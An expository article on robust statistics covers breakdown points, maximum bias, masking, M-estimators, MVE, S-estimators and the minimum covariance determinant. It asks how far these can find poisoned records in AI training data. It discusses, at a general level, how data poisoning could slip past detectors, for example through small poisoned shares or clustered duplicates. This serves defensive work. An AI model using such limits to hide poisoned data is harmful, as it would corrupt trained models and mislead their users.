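# How much contamination high-breakdown robust estimators tolerate, and whether they can find poisoned records in AI training data

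## Contamination, breakdown and bias: the ideas the question rests on

Robust statistics deals with data that is partly wrong. It aims for estimates close to those the good data alone would have given. A high-breakdown estimator is a robust statistic, such as a centre or a measure of spread, that stays bounded even when a large share of the data, at best almost half, is arbitrary. The median is the simplest example. The theory goes back to the 1960s, and the problem it addresses is familiar to anyone who assembles training data for AI models.

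Someone checking AI training data has a corpus of documents, images or prompts with answers, and knows that part of it is bad. Some records are scraping errors or spam, some have wrong labels, and a few may be poisoned, meaning that an attacker added or altered them to change what the trained model does. The person wants to estimate the corpus's typical properties without distortion from the bad records, and also wants a list of suspect records to inspect. An estimator that gets the typical properties right can still be poor at identifying the bad records.

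### Records as points, and the masking of outliers

Both tasks begin by using a model to convert each record into an embedding, a vector of p numbers (often hundreds or thousands), with similar records receiving nearby vectors. A corpus of n records becomes a cloud of n points in p dimensions. The cloud's location is its centre, a vector μ. Its scatter is a p × p matrix Σ that describes how far the points spread along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. The standard estimates of μ and Σ are the sample mean and the sample covariance matrix.

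Location and scatter together yield a measure of how unusual a record x is, the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

The inverse matrix scales distance in each direction by the data's spread in that direction. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 10 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation. A record 10 units from the centre along the first coordinate has distance 1, which is ordinary, while a record 10 units out along the second has distance 10. If the clean records follow a normal distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, and analysts commonly flag every record whose distance exceeds the square root of that distribution's 97.5 percent point. This cutoff is 2.7 for p = 2 and 11.4 for p = 100. By design, it flags 2.5 percent of clean records. In a corpus of a million records,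 that produces about 25,000 false alarms, so even if 1,000 poisoned records were all flagged, they would make up less than 4 percent of the flagged records.

A worse problem is that μ and Σ are estimated from data that include the outliers. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, illustrate this with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. A recording error turns the fourth into 63.1, which raises the mean from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. The usual test divides each value's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation and flags anything above 2.5. The wrong value scores only 1.79 and passes, because it has pulled the mean towards itself and increased the standard deviation. Rousseeuw and Hubert then replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the MAD, which is the median distance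 of the values from their median, multiplied by 1.4826 to match the standard deviation for normal data. The wrong value now scores 1,277.5.

Statisticians call this effect masking, and collecting more data does not remove it. If a share ε of the records sits together at a distance L from the rest, and L is so large that the spread of the clean records hardly matters, the mean moves to εL and the standard deviation becomes L√(ε(1 − ε)). Each bad record then scores √((1 − ε)/ε), which does not depend on L. The score is 2 at ε = 20 percent, and it cannot reach 2.5 once ε is about 14 percent or more. For a block of identical records, the same limit applies to the Mahalanobis distance in any number of dimensions p, while the cutoff rises with p. At p = 100, a block of duplicates that makes up 1 percent of the corpus has a distance of at most 10, below the cutoff of 11.4.

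In *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017) show masking in real data, using the quantities of 13 constituents in 59 Italian wines. Classical Mahalanobis distances flag none of the wines. Robust distances, which use the same formula with robust estimates of μ and Σ, make seven wines stand out clearly. The robust estimates here come from the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), an estimator built on the most compact part of the data. Outliers also caused the classical correlation of −0.37 between two of the constituents, malic acid and proline; the robust correlation is 0.10.

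The opposite error is swamping, in which bad records distort the fit so much that good records appear to be outliers. A record can also lie far from a sound fit without being bad. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the body and brain weights of 28 animal species, and the robust distances flag three dinosaurs, which are correct entries from a different population. A web corpus likewise contains many valid records that differ from the majority, such as verse among news reports or a rare language among English pages.

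One further property matters for vectors. An estimator is affine equivariant if it follows any shift, rotation or rescaling of the data. For an invertible matrix A and a vector b, a location estimate T and a scatter estimate C must satisfy

T(AX + b) = A T(X) + b and C(AX + b) = A C(X) Aᵀ,

where AX + b stands for the data set after the transformation of every record. Robust distances then stay the same under the transformation, and so does the list of suspects. The mean and covariance matrix have this property. The vector of coordinate-by-coordinate medians does not. Take three records at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their coordinate medians give (0, 0). Turn the axes by 45 degrees, take the medians again, turn back, and the answer is (0.5, 0.5).

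Equivariance looks attractive for embeddings because their axes usually have no meaning of their own, but it puts a ceiling on the breakdown point, and that ceiling is lower when n is not much larger than p. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, finds it more reasonable in practice to give up exact equivariance, because gross errors often affect single coordinates. This is a good argument for a table of measurements, but probably a weaker one for embeddings, where a corrupted document tends to change many coordinates at once.

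### How bad records enter the data

The damage depends on how the bad records got in. The contamination fraction, ε, is the share of records that do not come from the clean distribution.

Peter Huber's model of 1964 treats the data as a mixture. Each record comes from the clean distribution P₀ with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε from another distribution G, about which the model assumes nothing:

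P = (1 − ε)P₀ + εG

G may produce spam, garbled text or a thousand copies of one document. But the remaining clean records are still a fair sample of P₀, and much of the theory depends on this.

Under replacement contamination, an adversary inspects n clean records, picks εn of them and replaces them with anything at all. Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, calls this strong contamination and names data poisoning among the reasons for contaminated data. The adversary chooses which clean records disappear as well as what replaces them. For example, someone who wants a corpus to look better than it is could overwrite the worst-scoring fifth with top-scoring documents, which raises the average by both removing low scores and adding high ones.

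With addition, all n clean records stay and an attacker adds m more, so ε = m/(n + m). For example, adding 200,000 poisoned pages to 800,000 clean ones gives ε = 20 percent. Addition is the natural model for poisoned web text, because anyone can publish a page but few people can delete someone else's. An attacker who edits existing encyclopedia articles or flips labels in a shared data set is replacing records instead.

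For very large samples, addition and the mixture model are nearly equivalent. *When does the Tukey Median work?* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) therefore treats them as a single additive model, which it compares with corruption in total variation distance, the large-sample counterpart of replacement. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Any mixture with a share ε of bad records lies within total variation distance ε of the clean distribution, but not every distribution within that distance is such a mixture. A guarantee against replacement therefore covers addition, but a guarantee against addition does not necessarily cover replacement.

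In all of these models, the clean records come from one distribution and the bad records depart from it. That is a strong assumption for a whole web crawl. It is more plausible for a slice, meaning a part of the corpus, such as one source or topic, that the holder analyses separately.

### The breakdown point

Ten documents have the following quality scores on an open-ended scale: 61, 64, 66, 68, 70, 71, 73, 75, 77 and 80. The mean and the median are both 70.5. If a fault in the scoring program changes the 80 to 8,000, the median stays at 70.5, but the mean rises to 862.5, more than ten times the highest correct score. A larger error would raise the mean further, without limit.

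To do the most harm to the median, an adversary replaces low scores with huge ones. After four replacements, the remaining original scores are 70, 71, 73, 75, 77 and 80. The middle two of the ten scores are then 77 and 80, so the median is 78.5 however large the four planted scores are. If a fifth replacement removes the 70, the middle two become 80 and a planted score, and the adversary can move the median anywhere. Replacing just one of the ten scores is enough to do this to the mean.

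The finite-sample breakdown point turns this counting into a definition. Let T(X) be the estimate from a data set X of n records. In the replacement version, X′ ranges over all data sets that differ from X in m replaced records:

ε*(T, X) = min { m/n : sup ‖T(X′) − T(X)‖ = ∞ }

In the addition version, Y ranges over all sets of m added records:

ε*(T, X) = min { m/(n + m) : sup ‖T(X ∪ Y) − T(X)‖ = ∞ }

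Serfling (2009), in *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points*, states that the median breaks down after (n + 1)/2 replacements, rounded down, or n additions. For the ten scores, this gives breakdown points of 5/10 and 10/20, both equal to one half. The mean breaks down at 1/10 by replacement and 1/11 by addition. Such small differences vanish as n grows, and Serfling proves that if both versions have a limit, the limits are equal. Loh (2023), in the lecture slides *Robust statistics*, counts the largest number of bad records an estimator withstands instead of the smallest number that ruins it. Under that convention, the mean has breakdown point 0 and the median of ten scores has 4/10.

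One half is also the highest breakdown point that any location estimator can reach if it moves along with a shift of all the data. Davies and Gather (2007) prove a general version of this in *The Breakdown Point*. If an adversary replaces half of the records in X with copies shifted by an enormous amount, the other half stay in place. Shifting this whole data set back by the same amount produces a second data set, in which the replaced records return to their original values and the other half move. Both data sets therefore match X in half of their records, and either could be the corrupted version of X. Their estimates differ by the enormous shift, so at least one must lie far from T(X).

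Hubert and colleagues count a scatter matrix as broken when its largest eigenvalue (the variance along the direction of greatest spread) can grow without limit or its smallest eigenvalue can come arbitrarily close to zero. The second failure, called implosion, matters for finding outliers because the Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹, and a matrix with a zero eigenvalue has no inverse.

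Implosion can happen with very little contamination when values repeat. Davies and Gather give a sample of eleven numbers, five of which equal 1.3. Replacing one of the other six with 1.3 makes six of the eleven identical, and the MAD drops to zero. Its breakdown point on that sample is therefore 1/11, rather than the figure near one half usually quoted for it. Rounded quality scores and large numbers of duplicate documents also produce repeated values, so a textbook figure of 50 percent needs checking against the actual corpus.

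### Maximum bias

Replacing four of the ten documents' scores moved the median from 70.5 to 78.5. The median had not broken down, but it now lay between the scores of the two best original documents, so it described a typical document poorly. Not breaking down means only that an estimate stays bounded, and a bounded estimate can still be inaccurate.

What a user wants to know is how wrong the estimate can get at a given ε. This is the maximum bias, the largest distance between the estimate on contaminated data and the estimate on clean data, over every possible choice of G:

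B(ε) = sup over G of ‖T((1 − ε)P₀ + εG) − T(P₀)‖

The breakdown point is the smallest ε at which B(ε) becomes infinite. The values of B(ε) that matter in practice are those at smaller ε. Hampel, who introduced the breakdown point in a 1968 thesis, recalls that it was meant to supplement an analysis of very small contamination by indicating how far from the clean model that analysis stays useful. Loh describes the breakdown point in slides as "a very rough notion".

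For the median of normal data the whole curve follows from one line of algebra. Measure everything in standard deviations of the clean data, with the clean centre at 0, and let Φ(t) be the share of clean records below t. The worst contamination puts all bad records on one side, say the right. The median is then the point t with half of all records below it, and all of those are clean: (1 − ε)Φ(t) = 1/2. Hence

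B(ε) = Φ⁻¹( 1 / (2(1 − ε)) ),

the formula that Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, give for the univariate median. An adversary who replaces records can also delete clean ones on the left, which changes the condition to Φ(t) − ε = 1/2 and the shift to Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε), in agreement with the bound of Zhu and colleagues.

| Contamination fraction ε | Clean percentile at which the median lands (mixture) | Shift in standard deviations (mixture) | Shift in standard deviations (replacement) |
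| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 50.05 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 55.6 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 62.5 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 40% | 83.3 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| 49% | 98.0 | 2.06 | 2.33 |

If quality scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, 20 percent contamination can move the median by about 3 points under the mixture model and 5 under replacement. A shift of that size would hardly matter for telling good text from gibberish, but it would make a comparison between two crawls that differ by 2 points unreliable. At 0.1 percent, contamination moves the median too little to matter for nearly any purpose. That share can still be more than enough poison to change how a language model behaves, and an unchanged median does not show whether the poison is present.

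The derivation also shows that the bad records shift the median equally far wherever they lie to the right of t, so they need not be extreme. At 20 percent contamination, records at 0.4 standard deviations above the centre shift the median exactly as far as records at a million. No outlier rule would pick out the records at 0.4, since about a third of the clean records lie further to the right.

A better estimator cannot remove this error. Adrover and Ruiz credit Huber's 1964 paper with the result that the median has the smallest maximum bias of all equivariant location estimators. Some bias is unavoidable because contamination can make different populations indistinguishable. For example, two clean normal populations centred at −0.32 and +0.32 overlap so much that 20 percent of suitably chosen contamination turns both into the same distribution. An analyst who sees that distribution cannot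 tell which population it came from, so any single estimate must be at least 0.32 away from one of the two centres.

A larger corpus does not reduce the bias from contamination. Kamath bounds the median's error under strong contamination at order 1/√n + ε, for ε below one third. The first term is sampling noise, about 0.001 for a million records. The second does not depend on n, so with training sets of the usual size, nearly all the error is bias.

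For small ε the bias grows in proportion to ε, at about 1.25 standard deviations per unit of contamination for the median of normal data. Hampel's rule of thumb is that this kind of linear approximation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. For the median, a quarter of the breakdown point is 12.5 percent contamination, where the approximation gives a bias of 0.16 standard deviations and the exact value is 0.18. At 40 percent the approximation gives 0.50 and the exact value is 0.97. The bias rises steeply close to one half, though for normal data it is slow to become very large. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) bounds the median's error by a constant times √(log(en/(n − 2k))) standard deviations when k of n records are bad and k/n is at least one fifth. Even with 499,999 bad records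 in a million, this comes to several standard deviations. An error that large makes the estimate useless, but it doesn't count as breakdown because it is still bounded.

The bias curve is worse with more than one coordinate. John Tukey's generalisation of the median picks the point that maximises the number of records in the emptiest half-space whose boundary passes through it. Under the mixture model with normal data, Adrover and Ruiz put its maximum bias at 0.67 standard deviations for 20 percent contamination, twice the figure for a single coordinate, and at 1.47 for 30 percent. The maximum bias becomes infinite at one third contamination. Zhu and colleagues show that replacing records lowers the breakdown point further, to one quarter in three or more dimensions, in the worst case over symmetric clean distributions. They also show that projecting the corrupted distribution onto the set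 of symmetric distributions has a breakdown point of one half in the same setting.

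## 1964–1999: from the median to estimators that resist almost half the data

Robust statistics had the median from the start, a good estimator for a single coordinate. Robust distances also need a scatter matrix. It took statisticians until the early 1980s to find an affine equivariant one that tolerates a large share of bad records, and until 1999 to find a practical way to compute one for many thousands of records.

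### Making resistance measurable

Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992) considers one coordinate whose clean values are normally distributed and finds the estimators that do best under the worst contamination. These estimators lie between the mean and the median. Huber's estimate is the value t at which the pulls of all the records cancel. Each record's pull is proportional to its distance from t up to a limit k, and constant beyond that. A very large k gives the mean, and a k close to zero gives the median. For the ten quality scores with the 80 corrupted to 8,000, k = 10 points gives an estimate of 70.6, almost exactly the mean of the correct scores.

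Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls Huber's paper the founding paper of the field because it contains the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a model to be approximately valid. Hampel's thesis added the breakdown point in 1968. Hampel recalls thinking of it as the distance from the clean model to the nearest pole, a point where a function goes to infinity, as 1/x does at zero. Another inspiration was Joseph Hodges's 1967 idea of "tolerance of extreme values". Hampel defined the breakdown point for distributions, in effect infinitely large samples. In 1983 David Donoho and Huber published a finite-sample version, which applies to an actual data set.

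Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that in one dimension an estimator of the kind just described has a breakdown point of one half whenever the pull is symmetric and bounded and never weakens with distance. Hampel writes that reaching one half seemed trivial until Ricardo Maronna's results for several dimensions appeared in 1976.

### M-estimators of scatter and the 1/(p + 1) bound

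Maronna (1976), in *Robust M-Estimators of Multivariate Location and Scatter*, carried Huber's approach over to a location vector and a scatter matrix. Statisticians call estimators of this family M-estimators. For a centre t, the scatter estimate V is the solution of

V = (1/n) Σ u(sᵢ) (xᵢ − t)(xᵢ − t)ᵀ, with sᵢ = (xᵢ − t)ᵀ V⁻¹ (xᵢ − t).

Here sᵢ is the squared Mahalanobis distance of record i, and the weight u(s) falls as s grows, so distant records count for less in the covariance matrix V. Since V appears on both sides of the equation, a program starts with a rough V, computes distances and weights from it, recalculates V, and repeats until V settles.

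The function ψ(s) = s·u(s) measures the influence of a record at squared distance s. In a monotone M-estimator, ψ never falls as s grows and levels off at some value K. Multiplying the equation by V⁻¹ and taking the trace shows that the average of ψ(sᵢ) over all the records must equal p, with each of the p directions contributing exactly one.

An attacker can exceed the allowance of a single direction with very few records. Set the centre at 0 and let a share ε of the records sit at one distant point y. Multiplying the equation by V⁻¹y on both sides and dividing by yᵀV⁻¹y gives

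1 = ε ψ(yᵀV⁻¹y) + (a contribution from the clean records, never negative).

If V stayed bounded while y moved to infinity, ψ would rise to K and the bad records would contribute εK, which cannot be more than 1. So once ε exceeds 1/K, V has to grow without limit in the direction of y.

Choosing a small K helps against this attack, but K must be larger than p, and a K only just above p leaves the estimator open to bad records placed exactly at the centre. Those have ψ = 0, so the remaining share 1 − ε must supply the whole average of p with at most K each. That becomes impossible when ε exceeds 1 − p/K. The breakdown point is the smaller of the two limits:

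ε* = min(1/K, 1 − p/K).

The best choice is K = p + 1, which makes both limits equal to 1/(p + 1). Maronna derived the formula as an upper bound, and Tyler (1986), in *Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter*, proved it exact. The best possible breakdown point is 33 percent for p = 2, 9 percent for p = 10 and 1 percent for p = 100. For a 768-dimensional embedding, a common size for smaller text models, it is 0.13 percent, or about 1,300 records in a million.

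Tyler then found that the 1/K limit comes from outliers that lie together in a plane through the centre. A "plane" here is any flat subspace with fewer than p dimensions, including a line. If the outliers scatter in all directions instead, the breakdown point rises to min(p/K, 1 − p/K), which is close to one half when K = 2p. It rises because scattered outliers must use up the allowance of one unit in each of the p directions before V breaks down.

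With K = 2p, however, the breakdown point against outliers in a plane is only 1/(2p), or 0.065 percent at p = 768, about half of what K = p + 1 achieves. Tyler also shows that with K near p, all records have nearly the same influence whatever their distance. Bad records at ordinary distances can then cause breakdown if they make up between 1/(p + 1) and 1/p of the data and lie in a plane through the centre.

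Tyler concludes that the low breakdown point is a real weakness if contamination in or near a plane is plausible and nobody checks for it. Such contamination is plausible in text corpora. A thousand copies of one spam page share the same embedding, which defines a line with the centre, and pages filled in from one template should have embeddings close to each other. Randomly garbled text may be closer to the harmless case. Tyler also suggests using the weakness for detection. When outliers in a plane bring V close to breakdown, the directions in which V is largest point to them, so an analyst knows where to search.

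Dümbgen and Tyler later made this more precise in *On the Breakdown Properties of Some Multivariate M-Functionals*. They study an estimator that Tyler proposed in 1987, which uses only the direction of each record from the centre, not its distance. Its breakdown point is 1/p for smooth distributions, and rises to r/p if the contamination does not concentrate near any subspace of fewer than r dimensions. At p = 768, the estimator can therefore withstand 20 percent contamination only if the bad records spread over at least 154 dimensions. Dümbgen and Tyler add that M-estimators remain computable for very large p, while all the high-breakdown alternatives they list are computationally intensive, with approximate algorithms that are feasible only for small p.

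### Looking for a clean majority

Those alternatives start from the records that agree with one another. In *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008), Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst argue on combinatorial grounds that finding sufficiently many good records is more feasible than finding all the bad ones. Once a method has fitted the good records, it can identify the others by their distances from that fit. They regard robust estimation and outlier detection as essentially the same problem, provided that detection means finding "all the outliers that matter". A record matters in this sense only if it would distort the estimated location or scatter, but a poisoned record can change a trained model without doing so.

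Werner Stahel in 1981 and Donoho in 1982 independently proposed the first estimator of this kind. It looks at the data along every possible direction v and asks how far each record lies from the median in that direction, measured in units of the MAD. The largest value over all directions is the record's outlyingness:

uᵢ = sup over ‖v‖ = 1 of |vᵀxᵢ − medianⱼ(vᵀxⱼ)| / MADⱼ(vᵀxⱼ).

The Stahel–Donoho estimates are a weighted mean and a weighted covariance matrix that give small weights to records with large outlyingness. Suppose two quality scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and one document scores 1.5 above the centre on the first and 1.5 below it on the second. Neither score is unusual alone. But in the direction of the difference between the two scores, clean documents have a standard deviation of only 0.1, and this document lies 21 standard deviations from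 the centre. The estimator finds such records in principle, but no program can examine infinitely many directions, and Hubert and colleagues say that the heavy computation has limited its use.

Peter Rousseeuw introduced two further estimators in 1984. The minimum volume ellipsoid (MVE) is the smallest ellipsoid that contains at least h of the n records, with h a little over half. Van Aelst and Rousseeuw, in *Minimum Volume Ellipsoid*, define it as the centre t and matrix C that minimise det(C) subject to

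#{ i : (xᵢ − t)ᵀ C⁻¹ (xᵢ − t) ≤ c² } ≥ h,

where the constant c sets the scale of C so that it matches the covariance matrix for normal data. The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to the square root of det(C). Van Aelst and Rousseeuw write that the MVE was the first high-breakdown estimator of location and scatter in regular practical use.

An exact search would have to examine every subset of h records, so the usual program draws p + 1 records at random, the fewest that can determine an ellipsoid. It computes their mean and covariance matrix, scales the ellipsoid these define until it holds exactly h records, and calculates its volume. After many draws (3,000 by default in standard implementations), it keeps the smallest ellipsoid.

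The MVE is inefficient on clean data. Its sampling error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), while that of the mean shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so cutting the error to a tenth takes a thousand times as many records for the MVE but only a hundred times as many for the mean.

S-estimators reduce this waste by replacing the hard count with a smooth function of distance. An S-estimator minimises det(C) subject to

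(1/n) Σ ρ(dᵢ) ≤ b, where dᵢ = √( (xᵢ − t)ᵀ C⁻¹ (xᵢ − t) ).

The function ρ rises with distance and then stays flat. A common choice is Tukey's biweight, which is x²/2 − x⁴/(2c²) + x⁶/(6c⁴) up to x = c and c²/6 beyond that. The constant b is the average of ρ for clean data. A very distant record adds only c²/6 to the sum, however far away it is, so a share of 6b/c² of such records is enough to reach the limit b. That share is the breakdown point, and the choice of c sets it. If ρ instead jumps from 0 to 1 at distance c, the constraint limits the share of records outside an ellipsoid, and the S-estimator is the MVE. Davies (1987) proved in *Asymptotic Behaviour of S-Estimates of Multivariate Location Parameters and Dispersion Matrices* that S-estimators converge to the correct values and that, for sufficiently smooth ρ, their error shrinks at the same n^(−1/2) rate as that of the mean. In the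 1990s, statisticians learned that S-estimators can still fail to reject outliers when the data have many coordinates.

### The minimum covariance determinant, step by step

Rousseeuw's other proposal of 1984, the MCD, later became the most widely used of these estimators. The user first chooses h, the number of records to trust, between n/2 and n. Among all subsets of h records, the MCD selects the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant is the product of the variances along the principal axes, so a small value means the subset is compact. The subset's mean is the location estimate. The scatter estimate is the subset's covariance matrix multiplied by a correction factor, because the central part of a normal distribution is less spread out than the whole. For one-dimensional data with h equal to half the records, the factor is about 7.

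With a single coordinate, the search is easy because the best subset always consists of neighbours in sorted order. Suppose an adversary replaces the lowest four of the ten quality scores with 8,000, leaving 70, 71, 73, 75, 77 and 80. With h = 6, the MCD selects the six original scores and gives 74.3, while the median of all ten is 78.5. A tight cluster close to the clean data shifts the MCD more than a distant one does. If the adversary plants four scores of 80 instead, the most compact six are the 77 and the five 80s, and the MCD gives 79.5, which is worse than the median.

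In several dimensions, there are too many subsets to search them all, about 10²⁹ for 100 records and h = 51. The practical method uses the concentration step, or C-step, which improves any subset. Let H₁ be a subset of h records with mean μ₁ and covariance matrix Σ₁. The C-step computes every record's distance from μ₁, using Σ₁. The h records with the smallest distances form the new subset H₂, with mean μ₂ and covariance matrix Σ₂. Hubert and colleagues state the theorem behind this improvement: det(Σ₂) ≤ det(Σ₁), with equality only if the mean and covariance matrix both stay the same.

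The proof is short. Within H₁, the squared distances from μ₁ average exactly p, for the same reason as in the trace argument for M-estimators. H₂ contains the h smallest distances in the whole data set, so its average is at most p. Measuring H₂ from its own mean μ₂ can only lower the average further, and the result equals the trace of Σ₁⁻¹Σ₂. Hence

trace(Σ₁⁻¹Σ₂) ≤ p.

The p eigenvalues of Σ₁⁻¹Σ₂ therefore have an arithmetic mean of at most 1. Their geometric mean cannot exceed their arithmetic mean, so their product, det(Σ₂)/det(Σ₁), is also at most 1.

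Repeated C-steps eventually stop, because the determinant never rises and there are finitely many subsets, but they may stop at a subset whose determinant is not the smallest possible. In the example with four scores of 8,000, suppose the starting subset is those four, the 77 and the 80. Its mean is about 5,360. The six scores nearest to that mean are the same six, so the C-step changes nothing. The variance of this subset is much larger than that of the six original scores, but C-steps cannot move from this subset to those scores. The remedy is to start from many different subsets and keep the result with the smallest determinant.

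The raw MCD leaves out nearly half the data, which makes it imprecise when most of that data is good. For p = 10 and h near n/2, Hubert and colleagues report an efficiency of 20.5 percent for the variances in its scatter estimate, so 1,000 clean records yield about the precision that the ordinary covariance matrix gets from 205. A reweighting step raises the efficiency to 82 percent. It uses the raw MCD to compute every record's robust distance, gives weight 1 to records with distances below the chi-squared cutoff and weight 0 to the others, and takes the mean and a rescaled covariance matrix of the records with weight 1. Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw (1991) proved in *Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices* that such a step preserves the breakdown point.

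A record is then a suspect if its robust distance, computed from the reweighted estimates, exceeds the same cutoff. That cutoff comes from a chi-squared distribution, which is accurate only for large n. In smaller samples it often flags too many records, and an F-distribution gives a better approximation.

Users often settle for less than the maximum resistance. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst typically take h = 0.75n, which tolerates about 25 percent contamination. They cite Hampel and co-workers' view that 10 percent of outliers is quite common, so tolerating 25 percent leaves a margin. With this h, the reweighted location and scatter estimates have efficiencies of 94 and 88 percent in ten dimensions. Someone who expects 20 percent of a slice to be bad would have a smaller margin for underestimating ε.

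### FastMCD

Until the late 1990s, programs for the MCD could handle only a few hundred records in a few dimensions. Rousseeuw and Katrien Van Driessen's FastMCD algorithm of 1999 made the MCD practical for much larger data sets. The algorithm begins with random draws of p + 1 records, as the MVE program does. It uses the mean and covariance matrix of each draw to compute distances for all n records, and takes the h nearest as a starting subset.

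A small random draw is much more likely than a large one to contain only clean records. If 20 of 100 two-coordinate records are bad, three random records are all clean in 51 percent of draws, while 51 random records are all clean about once in 19 million draws. The advantage shrinks as the number of coordinates, p, grows, because each draw needs p + 1 records. At 20 percent contamination, the chance of a clean draw is roughly 0.8^(p+1), which is under 1 percent for p = 20. Statisticians were already disputing how far such resampling could be trusted.

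FastMCD saves time by stopping early on poor starts. It applies two C-steps to each starting subset, keeps the ten results with the smallest determinants, and runs only those ten to convergence. When n is large, it also divides the data into parts so that the early steps don't have to compute distances for every record. Like the exact MCD, FastMCD is affine equivariant.

The review by Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst describes two applications of the method. In one, Philips had measured nine characteristics of each of 677 metal parts from a new production line for television sets. Classical Mahalanobis distances showed only a few isolated outliers. Robust distances showed that parts 491 to 565, 11 percent of the total, formed a strongly deviating group, and that the process had changed after the first 100 parts. Engineers at Philips investigated and interpreted both findings. The method works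 best on this kind of contamination, where a minority of the data has a common cause and is well separated from a homogeneous majority.

The other data set came from a sky survey that recorded 27 variables for 137,256 celestial objects. Rousseeuw and Van Driessen selected six variables, and 132,402 objects remained after those with physically impossible values were removed. The objects' classical distances looked like those of a single normal population. The robust distances split them into a majority below the cutoff of 3.8 and a second group between 8 and 16. The astronomers recognised the majority as mainly stars and the second group as mainly galaxies. Like the dinosaurs among the animal species, the outlying records were correct but came from a different population.

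### The breakdown value of the MCD and the ceiling for all scatter estimators

The MCD can fail by explosion or implosion, and the number of bad records needed for each depends on h. Assume the clean records are in general position, meaning no more than p of them lie on any one hyperplane (a flat subspace of p − 1 dimensions that need not pass through the centre).

The MCD can explode only when it cannot leave out all the bad records. As long as at least h clean records remain, they form a subset with a bounded determinant. If a subset contains a very distant record and at least p + 1 clean records, which give it some extent in every direction, its determinant is much larger, so the MCD rejects it. Once an adversary has replaced n − h + 1 records, only h − 1 clean ones are left, so every subset of size h includes a bad record, and the adversary can place all the bad records as far away as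 desired.

For implosion, the adversary picks p clean records, which always lie on some hyperplane, and moves h − p other records onto it. That makes h records on one hyperplane. Their covariance matrix has determinant zero, the smallest possible, so the MCD selects them and collapses. Whichever failure needs fewer records determines the breakdown value:

ε* = min(n − h + 1, h − p) / n.

A larger h makes explosion easier and implosion harder. The two numbers balance at h = (n + p + 1)/2, and with rounding the breakdown value is then

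⌊(n − p + 1)/2⌋ / n,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Van Aelst and Rousseeuw give the same formula and the same best h for the MVE.

No affine equivariant scatter estimator can do better. Davies and Gather (2005) derive this in *Breakdown and Groups* from a general argument like the one for location, with a stretch in place of a shift. The stretch leaves every point of a hyperplane through p of the n records in place and multiplies distances from the hyperplane by an enormous factor. The adversary applies it to half of the other n − p records. Undoing the stretch on the whole corrupted data set gives a second data set, in which those records are back in their original positions and the other half are squeezed against the hyperplane. Each of the two data sets differs from the original in only about (n − p)/2 records, since the p records on the hyperplane never move. Equivariance requires the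 determinants of the two scatter estimates to differ by an enormous factor, so at least one must be far from the estimate for the original data.

For vectors with 20 coordinates the ceiling takes these values:

| Records n | Ratio n/p | Replaced records that can ruin the estimate | Ceiling on the breakdown point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 | 1.7 | 7 | 20.6% |
| 40 | 2 | 10 | 25% |
| 100 | 5 | 40 | 40% |
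| 200 | 10 | 90 | 45% |
| 400 | 20 | 190 | 47.5% |

A monotone M-estimator tolerates at most 1/21 contamination, or 4.8 percent, however large the number of records n is. The ceiling for equivariant estimators as a whole is about (1 − p/n)/2, where p is the number of dimensions, so it depends almost entirely on the ratio n/p. It drops to 20 percent only when n/p is near 1.7. For 768-dimensional embeddings, 3,840 records give a ratio of 5 and a ceiling of 40 percent, and a million records raise the ceiling to 49.96 percent.

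At five records per dimension, the formal guarantee covers 20 percent contamination with a wide margin. Formal breakdown therefore would not explain a very poor estimate at that level from 100 records of 20 coordinates. Caution is still warranted at this ratio because, with the most resistant choice of h, the raw MCD estimates the 210 distinct entries of a 20 × 20 covariance matrix from 60 records. Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five records per dimension to avoid excessive noise.

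General position is a strong assumption for some kinds of data. Davies and Gather give the general form of the ceiling as (1 − Δ)/2, where Δ is the largest share of records on any one hyperplane. An analyst might add a column to the embeddings that is 1 for documents containing computer code and 0 for the rest. If 95 percent of the documents have a 0, they all lie on one hyperplane, so the ceiling is 2.5 percent even with a million records. The MCD with h near half would collapse even on the clean data, because far more than h records share that hyperplane. Columns that are mostly constant therefore need separate treatment.

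### What the ceiling owes to equivariance

The stretching argument works only for equivariant estimators, whose estimates must stretch with the data. Davies and Gather point out that without equivariance, a breakdown point of 1 is easy to reach. An estimator that always returns the same number has a breakdown point of 1. So does a more sensible one that computes an ordinary least-squares slope and limits it to between −n and n, where n is the sample size, and it still converges to the correct slope as n grows. They know of no proof of an upper limit below 1 for a class of reasonable estimators that doesn't use equivariance.

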